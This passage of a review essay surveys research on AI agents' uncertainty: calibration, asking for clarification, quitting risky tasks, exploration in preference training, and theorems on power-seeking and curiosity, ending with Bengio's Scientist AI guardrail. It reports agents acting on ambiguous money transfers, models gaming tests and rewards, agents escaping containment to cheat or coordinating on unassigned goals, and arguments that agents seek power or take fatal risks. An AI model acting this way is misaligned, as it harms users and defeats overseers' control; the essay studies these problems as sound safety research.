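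Lin and colleagues identified each agent's first mistake using the household simulation's planner, which computed the best route to the goal. On average, the mistake came between a fifth and a third of the way through the run. At that step, the agents were about 85% confident in what they were doing. In about six of every ten runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in at most one run in ten. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps it had used to undo the mistake. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would have made most of these mistakes without asking.

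### Asking when a request is unclear

Sometimes an agent is able to do a task, but the person has left out a detail. Matsnev tested whether agents notice. In two of the benchmarks, half the tasks were missing a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and carried on.

Matsnev compared three sets of instructions on five models. The simplest required the agent to state its confidence at every step. The second also kept those statements in the agent's record so it could refer back to them. The third added a separate rating, from 0 to 1, of how unclear the request was, and required the agent to ask for clarification when the rating reached 0.5.

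The separate rating helped agents tell clear requests from unclear ones, which makes sense because a single confidence figure cannot distinguish a hard task from a vague one. F1, a standard measure, combines the share of unclear requests that an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed. Average F1 rose from 0.39 with the simplest instructions to 0.68 with the separate rating on household tasks, and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping. But the improvement was uneven, and GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the unclear shopping requests whichever instructions it had.

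However, agents completed slightly fewer tasks across all five benchmarks as the instructions grew longer. The success rate was 28.6% when the instructions asked only for confidence, 27.8% when the agent also kept a record of it, and 27.0% with the extra rating added. Matsnev calls this capability dilution. In runs that failed only with the longest instructions, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action.

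The average drop is too small to support a firm conclusion. Each figure covers about 2,500 runs, with one run per task, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of a point or more. The extra rating also raised success in some cases and lowered it in others. With it, GLM-4.7 asked about far more of the unclear shopping requests, and its success rate there rose from 11% to 19%. DeepSeek-v3.2 already asked about most of the unclear household requests without the extra rating. With it, the model asked more unnecessary questions, and its success rate fell from 54% to 23%. Every version of the instructions made the agent state its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how that requirement itself affects success. It does show that reporting uncertainty can interfere with the task, at least when the agent has to do both in one stretch of reasoning.

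### Training agents to predict their own failure

Matsnev suspects that instructions can only do so much and that models need training to estimate their uncertainty. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent stated its confidence c at each step, and once the run was over, each statement earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

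where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success. If it says 20%, it expects a reward of 0.84. If it says 90%, it expects only 0.35. The agent always does best by stating its true chance, which removes the incentive to bluff that Kalai and colleagues describe.

On household tasks, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed about as many tasks as before (roughly 20%). Most of the fall came from the agent learning to report lower confidence overall. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. Failed runs last much longer than successful ones, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to a successful run. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would therefore have had almost no calibration error, even though it could not tell which runs would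 fail.

More usefully, the agent also became better at predicting early in a run whether it would succeed. In the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent, rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, showed no clear improvement.

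Hathidara then compared different attempts at the same task. Training had made the agent better at recognizing which tasks were too hard for it, but not clearly better at noticing when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a second simulated environment, it did get slightly better at this, but only in the early steps. The two abilities help with safety in different ways. An agent that knows which tasks are too hard can hand them over before it starts. To avoid a disastrous step in a task it can normally do, it has to notice that this attempt is different.

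Some failures may be impossible to foresee. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks and ran each set-up five times. In 42% of the set-ups, the agent finished in some runs but not others. If much of that variation is chance, even an ideal forecaster could give only a probability of finishing, such as 60%.

### Giving the agent a way to check

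The agents in Wiedmann and colleagues' study had to find and operate specialist programs, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. When they had to predict their own scores, they guessed too high on average. Detailed task instructions reduced the overestimate, raised the scores and lowered the cost. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model, although it scored lower overall.

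Telling agents to check their work hardly changed what they did. They compared their answer with some reference in 19% of runs without such an instruction, and in 22% with the strictest one, which told them not to submit an answer until their own checks were convincing. Most of the time they checked only the answer's format. When the researchers instead gave them a tool that scored a draft answer, the share of runs with a comparison roughly tripled and the predictions became much more accurate. The tool compared the draft with the correct solution, which no real user would have. Weaker checks, such as a set of test cases, are available for many tasks, and they might improve an agent's self-knowledge more than asking it how sure it is.

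An agent can misjudge its own abilities by trusting itself too little, as well as by being overconfident. On one astronomy quiz, the main model alone would have scored 97%, while the specialist program it could call on scored 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

### Letting agents quit

Most of these experiments measured whether confidence predicts failure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm. It tested 12 models on 144 tasks in which the agent used tools such as a bank account, a smart lock or a hospital's records, all simulated by a language model. Each request was harmless but left out something important. A language model then graded every run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

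In one case, a user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, which contained two addresses. With the standard instructions, the agent sent everything to the first one. With added permission to quit at any time, it noticed the ambiguity, reasoned "To be helpful, I must complete the task", and sent the money anyway. With instructions that required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address to use.

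On average, simply having the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points. The detailed instructions raised it by about 0.4 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effects varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit 12% and rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Llama 3.1 8B quit less than 1% and became slightly less safe.

Plaut, who supervised the work, points out that it lacked an important control. The detailed instructions also told the agent to be careful, and nobody tested a version that said this without mentioning quitting. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful.

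The grading raises a further doubt, because an agent that quit every task would have scored very well. The grader's instructions were to give an agent that quit a risky task full marks for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. Even an agent that quit an easy task was to get 1 for helpfulness, about what the average model earned by trying.

By a rough calculation, Claude 4 Sonnet would have averaged about 2.5 for safety if it had quit 72% of the tasks at random, received the full 3 for each quit, and scored its usual 1.0 on the rest. Its actual average was 2.2. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 1.9, below its actual 2.1. If every quit earns a 3, only three of the 12 models did better than random quitting. But the grader may have given some quits less than 3, so the scores alone don't show whether the agents quit the right tasks.

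The experiment still supports the conclusion that some agents will stop before a risky action if their instructions clearly require it, and that many will not if quitting is merely allowed. It doesn't show that better estimates of uncertainty reduce harm, because nobody measured or improved the agents' estimates. Hathidara did improve agents' estimates, but counted only completed tasks. Task failure is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that gives up has failed without hurting anyone, while one that sends money to the wrong address may report a success. A direct test would give the same agent better or worse estimates, keep its rule for stopping the same, and count the harmful actions.

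### How a confidence figure can mislead

A supervisor who trusts an agent's confidence scores will check less of its work. The best signal Li and colleagues found in their study was final-step confidence. If a supervisor reviewed only the answers that scored below 90% on it, then on the study's averages she would review about 54 of every 100 answers and catch 47 of the 62 wrong ones. Of the 46 answers she accepted without review, about 15, or one in three, would be wrong. If she used to check those answers and stopped because of the scores, she could end up worse off than with no scores.

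Good calibration doesn't ensure that an agent's confidence can predict which runs will fail. Lin and colleagues tried to recalibrate the Llama agent, which had tended to be more confident in its failed runs. They used a standard method that replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, but never reverses the order of the confidences. Because that order was backwards, the method could do no better than give nearly every step the same confidence of about 11%, the share of all steps that belonged to successful runs. The calibration error fell from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but the new confidences gave no clue to which runs would fail.

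An average can also hide errors that cancel out. On the search questions, the Qwen agent was about 17 percentage points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Applying the same correction to all steps together reduced the overall calibration error to 0.03 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. All four models that Lin and colleagues tested became more overconfident towards the end of a run. The confidence estimates therefore overstated the chance of success most in long runs, which were also the most likely to fail.

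## Does the same skill make agents more capable?

An agent that recognizes what it doesn't know can avoid unfamiliar situations, which is the use safety advocates have in mind. It can also seek them out and learn from them, which makes it more capable. Mathematically, the two uses can differ only in the sign of the uncertainty term.

### One estimate, two uses

Suppose an agent estimates that option A is worth 5, give or take 1, and that option B is worth 4, give or take 3. The "give or take" figure is the spread, which measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The agent can use it in three ways:

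| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the spread | 5 | 4 | A |
| Add the spread (optimism) | 6 | 7 | B |
| Subtract the spread (pessimism) | 4 | 1 | A |

The optimistic agent tries B because B could be worth as much as 7. If B is worth 7, the agent finds out and benefits from then on. If B is worth only 4, the spread shrinks as the agent gains experience. Once the spread has fallen to 1, B scores only 5 and the agent goes back to A. The pessimistic agent never tries B, so it never learns what B is worth. It may miss a gain, but it avoids any harm B might do.

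Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both rules into one formula for training chatbots. Developers normally look for the reward function that best explains people's choices between answers. Mei and colleagues add a term for how much reward the chatbot could earn if that reward function were correct:

score of a reward function = fit to people's choices + sign × α × best achievable reward

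The constant α sets how much the extra term matters. Mei and colleagues give the term a sign of +1 when developers can keep collecting choices. If two reward functions fit the choices about equally well, this sign favours the one that predicts more reward, so the chatbot tries answers that might turn out to be very good. They use −1 when developers have only a fixed set of choices. This favours the function that predicts less reward, so the chatbot keeps to answers that the evidence supports. In small simulated tests, the +1 version lost slightly more than a standard method over the first 100 rounds but did better in the long run.

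*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, lists the same two uses for them: steering a chatbot away from answers with uncertain rewards, and choosing which answers people should judge next. Improving the estimates for one use improves them for the other.

### Three ways to explore

An uncertainty bonus is the simplest way to make an agent explore. Ma and Lee (2025) point out in *EUBRL* that when an agent is very unsure of an option, its average estimate of the reward is also unreliable, and a bonus doesn't correct that error. Their agent instead takes a weighted average of its reward estimate and its uncertainty, giving more weight to uncertainty the less it knows about an option.

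They prove that, with a finite number of situations and actions, this agent's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps therefore lead to only about ten times as much regret, and over long periods no algorithm can guarantee much better. But they measure regret only from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet this guarantee and still fall into a permanent trap like the one in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

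Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, relies on chance instead of a bonus. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, so that more probable hypotheses come up more often.
2. It acts as if that hypothesis were true.
3. It updates its beliefs in the light of the result.

The agent draws a plausible value for each of options A and B and picks the one with the higher draw. If its beliefs are bell curves with the spreads above, it picks B about 38% of the time. If the averages stay the same and both spreads shrink to 0.3, it picks B only about 1% of the time. So the agent experiments a lot while it is unsure and almost stops once it knows the answer.

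Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a Thompson sampler out of language models. One test was Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden five-letter word. One language model keeps a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty about the word. Another proposes a word that fits the summary, and a third plays as if that word were the answer. In tasks that depend on good exploration, this design could do considerably better than other language-model agents. In a task with random outcomes, it kept losing reward at a steady rate with GPT-4o, but did about as well as the classic algorithm with the more capable o1-mini.

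Information-directed exploration chooses the action whose result should teach the agent most. In preference training, the action is a question about which of two answers is better. Suppose three reward models predict how likely people are to prefer the first answer in each pair:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Pair Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The models' average prediction is 50% for both pairs. For pair Y, every model predicts that people are evenly split, so the uncertainty is aleatoric and one more opinion would add little. For pair X, the models' predictions conflict, and people's choices will show which are wrong.

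Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared this rule with a form of Thompson sampling. They trained reward models on simulated choices and used them to pick the best of 100 answers from a small language model. The information-seeking rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting questions about answers that earlier data had already shown were probably poor. With Thompson sampling, about 3,000 questions matched the result of 30,000 ordinary ones.

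Their experiment also gives fairly clean evidence that the uncertainty estimates themselves sped up learning. The best method without them learned much more slowly than Thompson sampling, although its reward model predicted individual choices about as well. On one prompt, the simulated judge preferred one of two answers 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point favoured the other. The Thompson sampler's estimate was still uncertain, and further questions corrected it, while the method without uncertainty estimates never recovered.

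### Ten times fewer labels

In the 2024 experiment, only the reward model learned. In March 2026, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind trained the chatbot as well, starting from a version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion weights (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026).

Their reward model has one large shared network and 101 small "heads" that each turn its output into a score. The main head provides the reward that trains the chatbot. The other 100 only measure uncertainty. Each of them adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. The random networks make the heads disagree at first, and training makes them agree only where there is evidence. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of weights, so this needs far less compute than an ensemble of 100 full reward models.

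For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. The chatbot writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
3. The program selects the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. A judge chooses the better answer, and this choice becomes one label.

After every 64 labels, the program updates both the reward model and the chatbot.

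In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a judge's choice between those gives no information about what people want. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral."

A chatbot trained with this method on fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000, measured by how often the judge preferred each chatbot's answers to the original model's.

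Asghari and colleagues simulated human feedback with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices. The same model supplied the labels and scored the finished chatbots, so the experiment could not detect a chatbot that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both. On those curves, a million labels with the new method would match a billion with the standard one. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels available in the experiment. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, accepts the measured gain within the simulation but gives less weight to the projection, which might not hold for real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

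### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

The new method differs from standard training in several ways. Asghari and colleagues also tested two methods in between, which helps to separate the causes:

| Method | When the chatbot is updated | Which answers the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline (standard) | After all the labels are in | Two random answers from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two random answers from the latest version |
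| Online | After every 64 labels | Two random answers from the current version |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The pair that the heads disagree about most |

Only the method in the last row uses uncertainty. Periodic and online training both beat the offline method, but neither did nearly as well as the information-directed one. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both updating the chatbot continually and choosing the questions well.

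Online training also needed a fix unrelated to uncertainty. The training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that people prefer it, minus one half, so an answer with a 60% chance gets +0.1 and one with a 40% chance gets −0.1. With this signal alone, the chatbot improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. A separate reward model also mattered, since online training without one did only somewhat better than the offline method.

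The information-directed method had one other advantage, a more complex main head. But the other methods did no better with such a head, so the gap between the last two rows is a reasonable measure of what uncertainty adds. Asghari and colleagues describe that gap as large, but they deliberately leave out some details another laboratory would need to reproduce it.

Their rule for choosing pairs is essentially the information-seeking rule that fell behind in 2024. It may have done better this time because the chatbot was also learning, so fewer of its candidate answers were poor ones that the rule could waste questions on.

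Other work suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used several selection methods to build sets of labelled pairs for training models. Two established methods, including the kind of Thompson sampling that had done best in 2024, did worse than choosing pairs at random. They found good answers, but two equally good answers differ too little for a model to learn from the pair. Two new methods that produced pairs with clearer differences in quality did better than random choice.

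*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based selection with random choice for the same number of labels, and found that random choice was hard to beat. This raises the question of how much selection can add when a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant. Using uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed, but developers can't expect a tenfold reduction wherever they use it.

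### A cornerstone of safe superintelligence?

Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". They argue that informative data helps AI systems learn both new capabilities and human preferences faster, and that the systems need those preferences to guide how they use their capabilities.

There is a good argument for this view. If a developer can get the same result from 20,000 labels as from 200,000, it could spend ten times as long on each label for the same total effort. The extra time would help most where quick opinions are unreliable and experts are scarce, such as in judging whether medical advice is safe. Asghari and colleagues also suggest combining their method with AI help for the judges, because people will find it hard to compare very advanced systems' answers unaided.

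One objection is that reducing the labels that preference training needs speeds up every use of it, because the method learns whatever the judge prefers. A company that wants its chatbot to sell more aggressively would save as many labels as one that wants its chatbot to be honest.

The experiment itself is better evidence for the reply. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and similar tasks, and the only measure was which answer the judge preferred, with no separate test of safety. In one of the paper's examples, a multiple-choice problem about walking speed, the chatbot with standard training makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options is right, while the one with efficient exploration gets the correct answer. This shows greater ability, though a single example proves little.

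Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote more openly about capabilities in the 2024 paper. They argued that people can recognize a brilliant idea they could never have had themselves. If a model generates millions of ideas, people could pick out the ingenious ones and, with enough feedback, train the model to produce more. They thought "superhuman ingenuity" might arrive "much, perhaps decades, sooner" with efficient exploration. The 2026 paper proposes extending the method to agents.

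The capability benefit therefore comes automatically, while the safety benefit depends on what developers do with the labels they save. Whether preference training has made AI safer overall is part of the wider dispute about safety research. One weakness of this method as a safety tool is that the heads estimate what the judge will choose, so more labels cannot show that the judge is wrong. All 100 heads also share one network, so they may share mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did, and nothing prompts the program to ask about a mistake that every head makes.

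### Mathematics and code

Other kinds of learning besides preference training also benefit. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to tasks where a program can score the result. The usual method, GRPO, has a language model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than average. POETS trains 16 versions of the model at once, which share nearly all their weights and differ only in a small addition to the final layer.

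Each version gives every attempt a random weight, usually 0, 1 or 2, so each learns from slightly different evidence. The versions therefore tend to give different answers where there is little evidence. A version picked at random writes each new attempt. This approximates Thompson sampling, because each version represents one hypothesis about which answers earn a reward. Training took only 7.7% longer than with a single version.

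On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, POETS learned from fewer attempts than GRPO. Training repeatedly on the same problems made GRPO settle on poor solutions, but affected POETS less. On 175 programming problems, the models earned rewards for passing public tests, which averaged fewer than three per problem. Menet and colleagues checked the programs against about 37 hidden tests per problem. GRPO became too specialized in the public tests, while POETS also improved on the hidden ones.

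That comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO. Menet and colleagues had given it an extra part that learns quickly, to match the structure of POETS, and they say this contributed to the problem. The result still matters for safety because a program that passes the visible tests without solving the task is a simple case of gaming a reward. Here one change seems to have made a model better at programming and less likely to game its tests.

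Menet and colleagues also used POETS to search for stable proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits. POETS generally needed fewer attempts than other language-model methods, though simple evolutionary algorithms eventually found better circuits. In the molecule searches, the disagreement between versions had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50 with their errors, close to the maximum of 0.58 for perfectly calibrated estimates. Adding randomness without estimating uncertainty worked less well, which suggests that the improvement came from the uncertainty estimates. The method does not depend on what the reward measures, so it could help a search for poisons as much as a search for medicines.

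### Simulated robots

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) return to the optimistic rule in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. Their system, DEVOTE, learns two policies for a simulated robot. One aims for the highest estimated reward. The other, which controls the robot during training, aims for the highest total of estimated reward plus uncertainty. The uncertainty bonus includes what the robot could discover later, so the robot will go through familiar situations to reach unfamiliar ones.

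In one task, a four-legged robot earns rewards for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path. An agent that follows those rewards alone tends to get stuck. In a second task, a robot earns rewards for lifting an object but gets no hint about where to put it. DEVOTE found the goal earlier than four other methods in both tasks and earned the most reward. Thompson sampling, one of the four, explored a maze well but helped little in two other exploration tests. All these tests took place in simulation. The two robot tasks involved tens of millions of practice steps, and the robots received exact measurements instead of camera images.

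DEVOTE assumes that similar situations lie close together, so its uncertainty about a situation grows with the distance from what it has already experienced. Plaut and colleagues' agent judges familiarity in a similar way, but it stops and asks for help in unfamiliar situations, while DEVOTE's optimistic robot seeks them out.

Progress on exploration could therefore also help cautious agents. Diaz-Bone and colleagues improved their estimates partly by checking that uncertainty was high in situations the robot had rarely visited. The theorems about mentors depend on reliably detecting such situations. But Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that their assumption about distance may fail when an agent must learn its own representation of the world. The CoinRun agent learned a representation that apparently left out the coin.

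### Why exploration can use poorer estimates

Caution requires more accurate uncertainty estimates than exploration does. A developer who uses the estimates to guide exploration loses roughly a tenth of the benefit if they miss one informative question in ten. But a cautious agent won't avoid a danger its estimates miss, so even if they miss only one in ten, a single case may be enough for a disaster.

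The experiments fit this pattern. Uncertainty estimates from several heads on one shared network were good enough to reduce the number of labels needed, and estimates from small variations on one model were good enough for mathematics and code. Yet even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not stop chatbots from gaming their reward. Better uncertainty estimates will therefore probably make agents more capable before they make them dependably safer.

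Exploration has this advantage only where mistakes are harmless, as with a wasted label or a simulated fall. An agent that explores where mistakes are permanent needs estimates as reliable as a cautious agent's.

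## Can the drive to reduce uncertainty be dangerous, and would an AI without goals avoid the danger?

Even an agent that isn't rewarded for exploring often has a reason to gather information, because knowing more helps with almost any task. This is usually welcome, but it becomes dangerous if the agent takes serious risks or gains control over people to find something out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed building AI that estimates its uncertainty but has no goals. Such a system could identify what information would be useful without trying to obtain it.

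### What information is worth

Suppose a delivery robot can try a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, or take a longer road, which is always worth 6. The bridge is open half the time, so trying it is worth 5 on average, and the robot takes the road. With an accurate traffic report, the robot would cross when the bridge is open and take the road otherwise, averaging 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The report is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2. A report that couldn't change the robot's route would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm, because the robot could ignore it.

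The mathematician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that this holds in general. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, free information never makes the expected result worse:

average over possible reports of (best expected utility given the report) ≥ best expected utility without a report

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a closely related argument to show that information is useful for almost any goal, by comparing the sets of results that an agent can bring about. Before looking in the boxes, the attic robot from the off-switch game can throw them out or leave them. After looking, it can still do either, but it can also throw them out only if they hold no photographs, or only if they do. Looking adds two plans and removes none. A robot that serves its owner would use the plan that spares her photographs, and a robot with the goal of destroying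 them would use the opposite plan, so both gain from looking.

To cover goals in general, Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an advantage, such as extra money or computing power, would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goals, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it.

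The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had remarked that a similar definition of power makes this kind of result easy to prove but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the theorems also have implications for behaviour, since agents may accept losses and risks to gain information or power. But Tarsney doesn't claim that they predict very much. Getting information almost always requires giving something up, and most real choices open some options while closing others, so we often can't use the theorems to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. They are more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

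The same arithmetic explains why an uncertain agent defers to people. In the off-switch game, asking the owner raised the robot's expected result from 0 to 5. If she were away, the robot would accept a loss of up to 5 to get the same knowledge from another source, such as her diary. If she is at home and the robot loses nothing by asking her, the diary is worth only what it adds to her answer. An uncertain agent therefore defers to people as long as they are its best source, allowing for what it loses by consulting them. The problem of fully updated deference begins when they no longer are. The robot would count the invasion of her privacy as a loss only if it already knew that she minded.

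### Does curiosity itself lead to power?

In Tarsney's argument, an agent seeks information and power because they help it achieve something else. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that curiosity by itself leads an agent to seek power, even when power brings no immediate reward.

Their argument relies on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the situation that results. An agent in a room with four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because it can choose among four results. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, its empowerment is zero.

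Empowerment is hard to compute exactly, so researchers usually estimate it with a second model that looks at a result and guesses which actions led to it. The better the guesses, the closer the estimate comes to the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. In their equations, the agent's current policy takes the place of the guesses, and the optimal policy takes the place of the correct answers. The result is:

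variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's policy and the optimal policy

As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent of this kind maximizes its empowerment.

Most of the conclusion comes from the substitution. A guess about which actions caused a result is different from a rule for choosing actions, and closing the gap makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent more control. Suppose an agent earns the most reward by walking into a sealed room and staying there. As it learns to do this, its policy approaches the optimal one and the gap closes, so by this definition it has maximized its variational empowerment, even though nothing it does in the room makes any difference.

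Curiosity also doesn't always lead an agent toward control. An agent can reduce its uncertainty by reading about distant galaxies without gaining any control. It also has nothing to learn from a control room it already understands, even though the room offers plenty of control. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments that might connect curiosity with control, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment.

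Some engineers reward agents for empowerment to make them explore, and such an agent will still prefer the position with more control when two positions otherwise offer the same reward. Hayashi and Takahashi also warn that even an AI that pursued scientific truth out of pure curiosity could seek power. Their own equations support this warning less well than Tarsney's argument does. An agent whose only goal was knowledge would still have a use for laboratories, computers and electricity that people wanted for other things.

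### An agent that must try everything

Curiosity can also be fatal to the agent. The proof that Ebtekar and Cohen cited in their work on Golden Handcuffs is in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached, in any environment that a computer could simulate.

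Suppose such an agent pulls a lever nine times, with poor results, and never pulls it again. A second world could be identical to the real one until the tenth pull, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it would also stop after nine pulls in the second and miss the maximum reward. To be certain of becoming optimal in every world, it must pull the lever a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh. This applies to any sequence of actions that the agent keeps getting the chance to perform. Golden Handcuffs uses the same kind of hypothesis in reverse.

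Some of those sequences are dangerous, and a small risk repeated often enough becomes a near-certainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose this one ability without losing many others. The theorem also applies to other disasters, including disasters for people: any that the agent remains able to cause will eventually happen.

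The proof assumes that the real world never offers nearly maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward would have no reason to keep looking. But Cohen and colleagues report that the three main designs with this kind of optimality, one of which uses Thompson sampling, try everything even without the assumption.

An agent that simply maximizes its expected reward can avoid this outcome. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come. Trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so it chooses the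 action that gives 0.5. It may miss something better, but it no longer takes the risk of exploring. The danger comes from requiring an agent to be certain of finding the best policy, and designers can drop that requirement.

Cohen and colleagues replace this guarantee with a more modest one. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It has the same long-run guarantees as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and the agents that try everything.

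### Keeping the uncertainty and dropping the goals

An agent with a mentor still has a goal, so it still has a reason to seek information and power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict but not act. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its question-answering machine uses them to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. Both parts represent their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't give a confident answer when several theories fit the data equally well.

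Such a system could also calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. But Good's theorem is about agents that choose actions for their results, and a system that only calculates the value of an experiment has no reason to run it or acquire the equipment for it.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes many current problems to training assistants to please people, which in effect makes them care about the consequences of what they write. This can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended. In September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cited incidents from the previous few months in which agents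 escaped containment to cheat on tasks or worked together towards goals nobody had given them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to train such a system. Learning to predict human text may teach a chatbot to imitate human drives. The paper's design would instead label most text as something that somebody wrote. "The bridge is closed" would become "a blogger wrote that the bridge is closed", and the predictor would estimate separately whether the bridge is closed. Likewise, the predictor would treat a sentence such as "I must survive" as evidence about its writer and would have no reason to adopt it as a goal.

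The design also requires what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happens after people use its forecasts. Without this rule, a system rewarded for correct forecasts could predict that a bank would fail, frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and so make its forecast come true.

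A forecast can still affect the world after training. For example, a bank might survive if the system announces a 5% risk of failure and collapse if it announces 95%, so either forecast would look accurate. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system did not exist. The 2026 paper instead has the predictor treat the announcement as an event with consequences, and leaves the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to a separate program with explicit rules. Someone must still decide which outcome is better, but others can inspect the rules.

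### A bound on the probability of harm

To act as a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. But an estimate based on the best-supported theory could be wrong, because that theory may be false. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the risk under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

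They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. The most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the right member's, so it gives a safe upper limit. But a large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to dismiss implausible members without dismissing the right one, which it does as follows:

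1. It gives every theory a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The true theory must be on the list.
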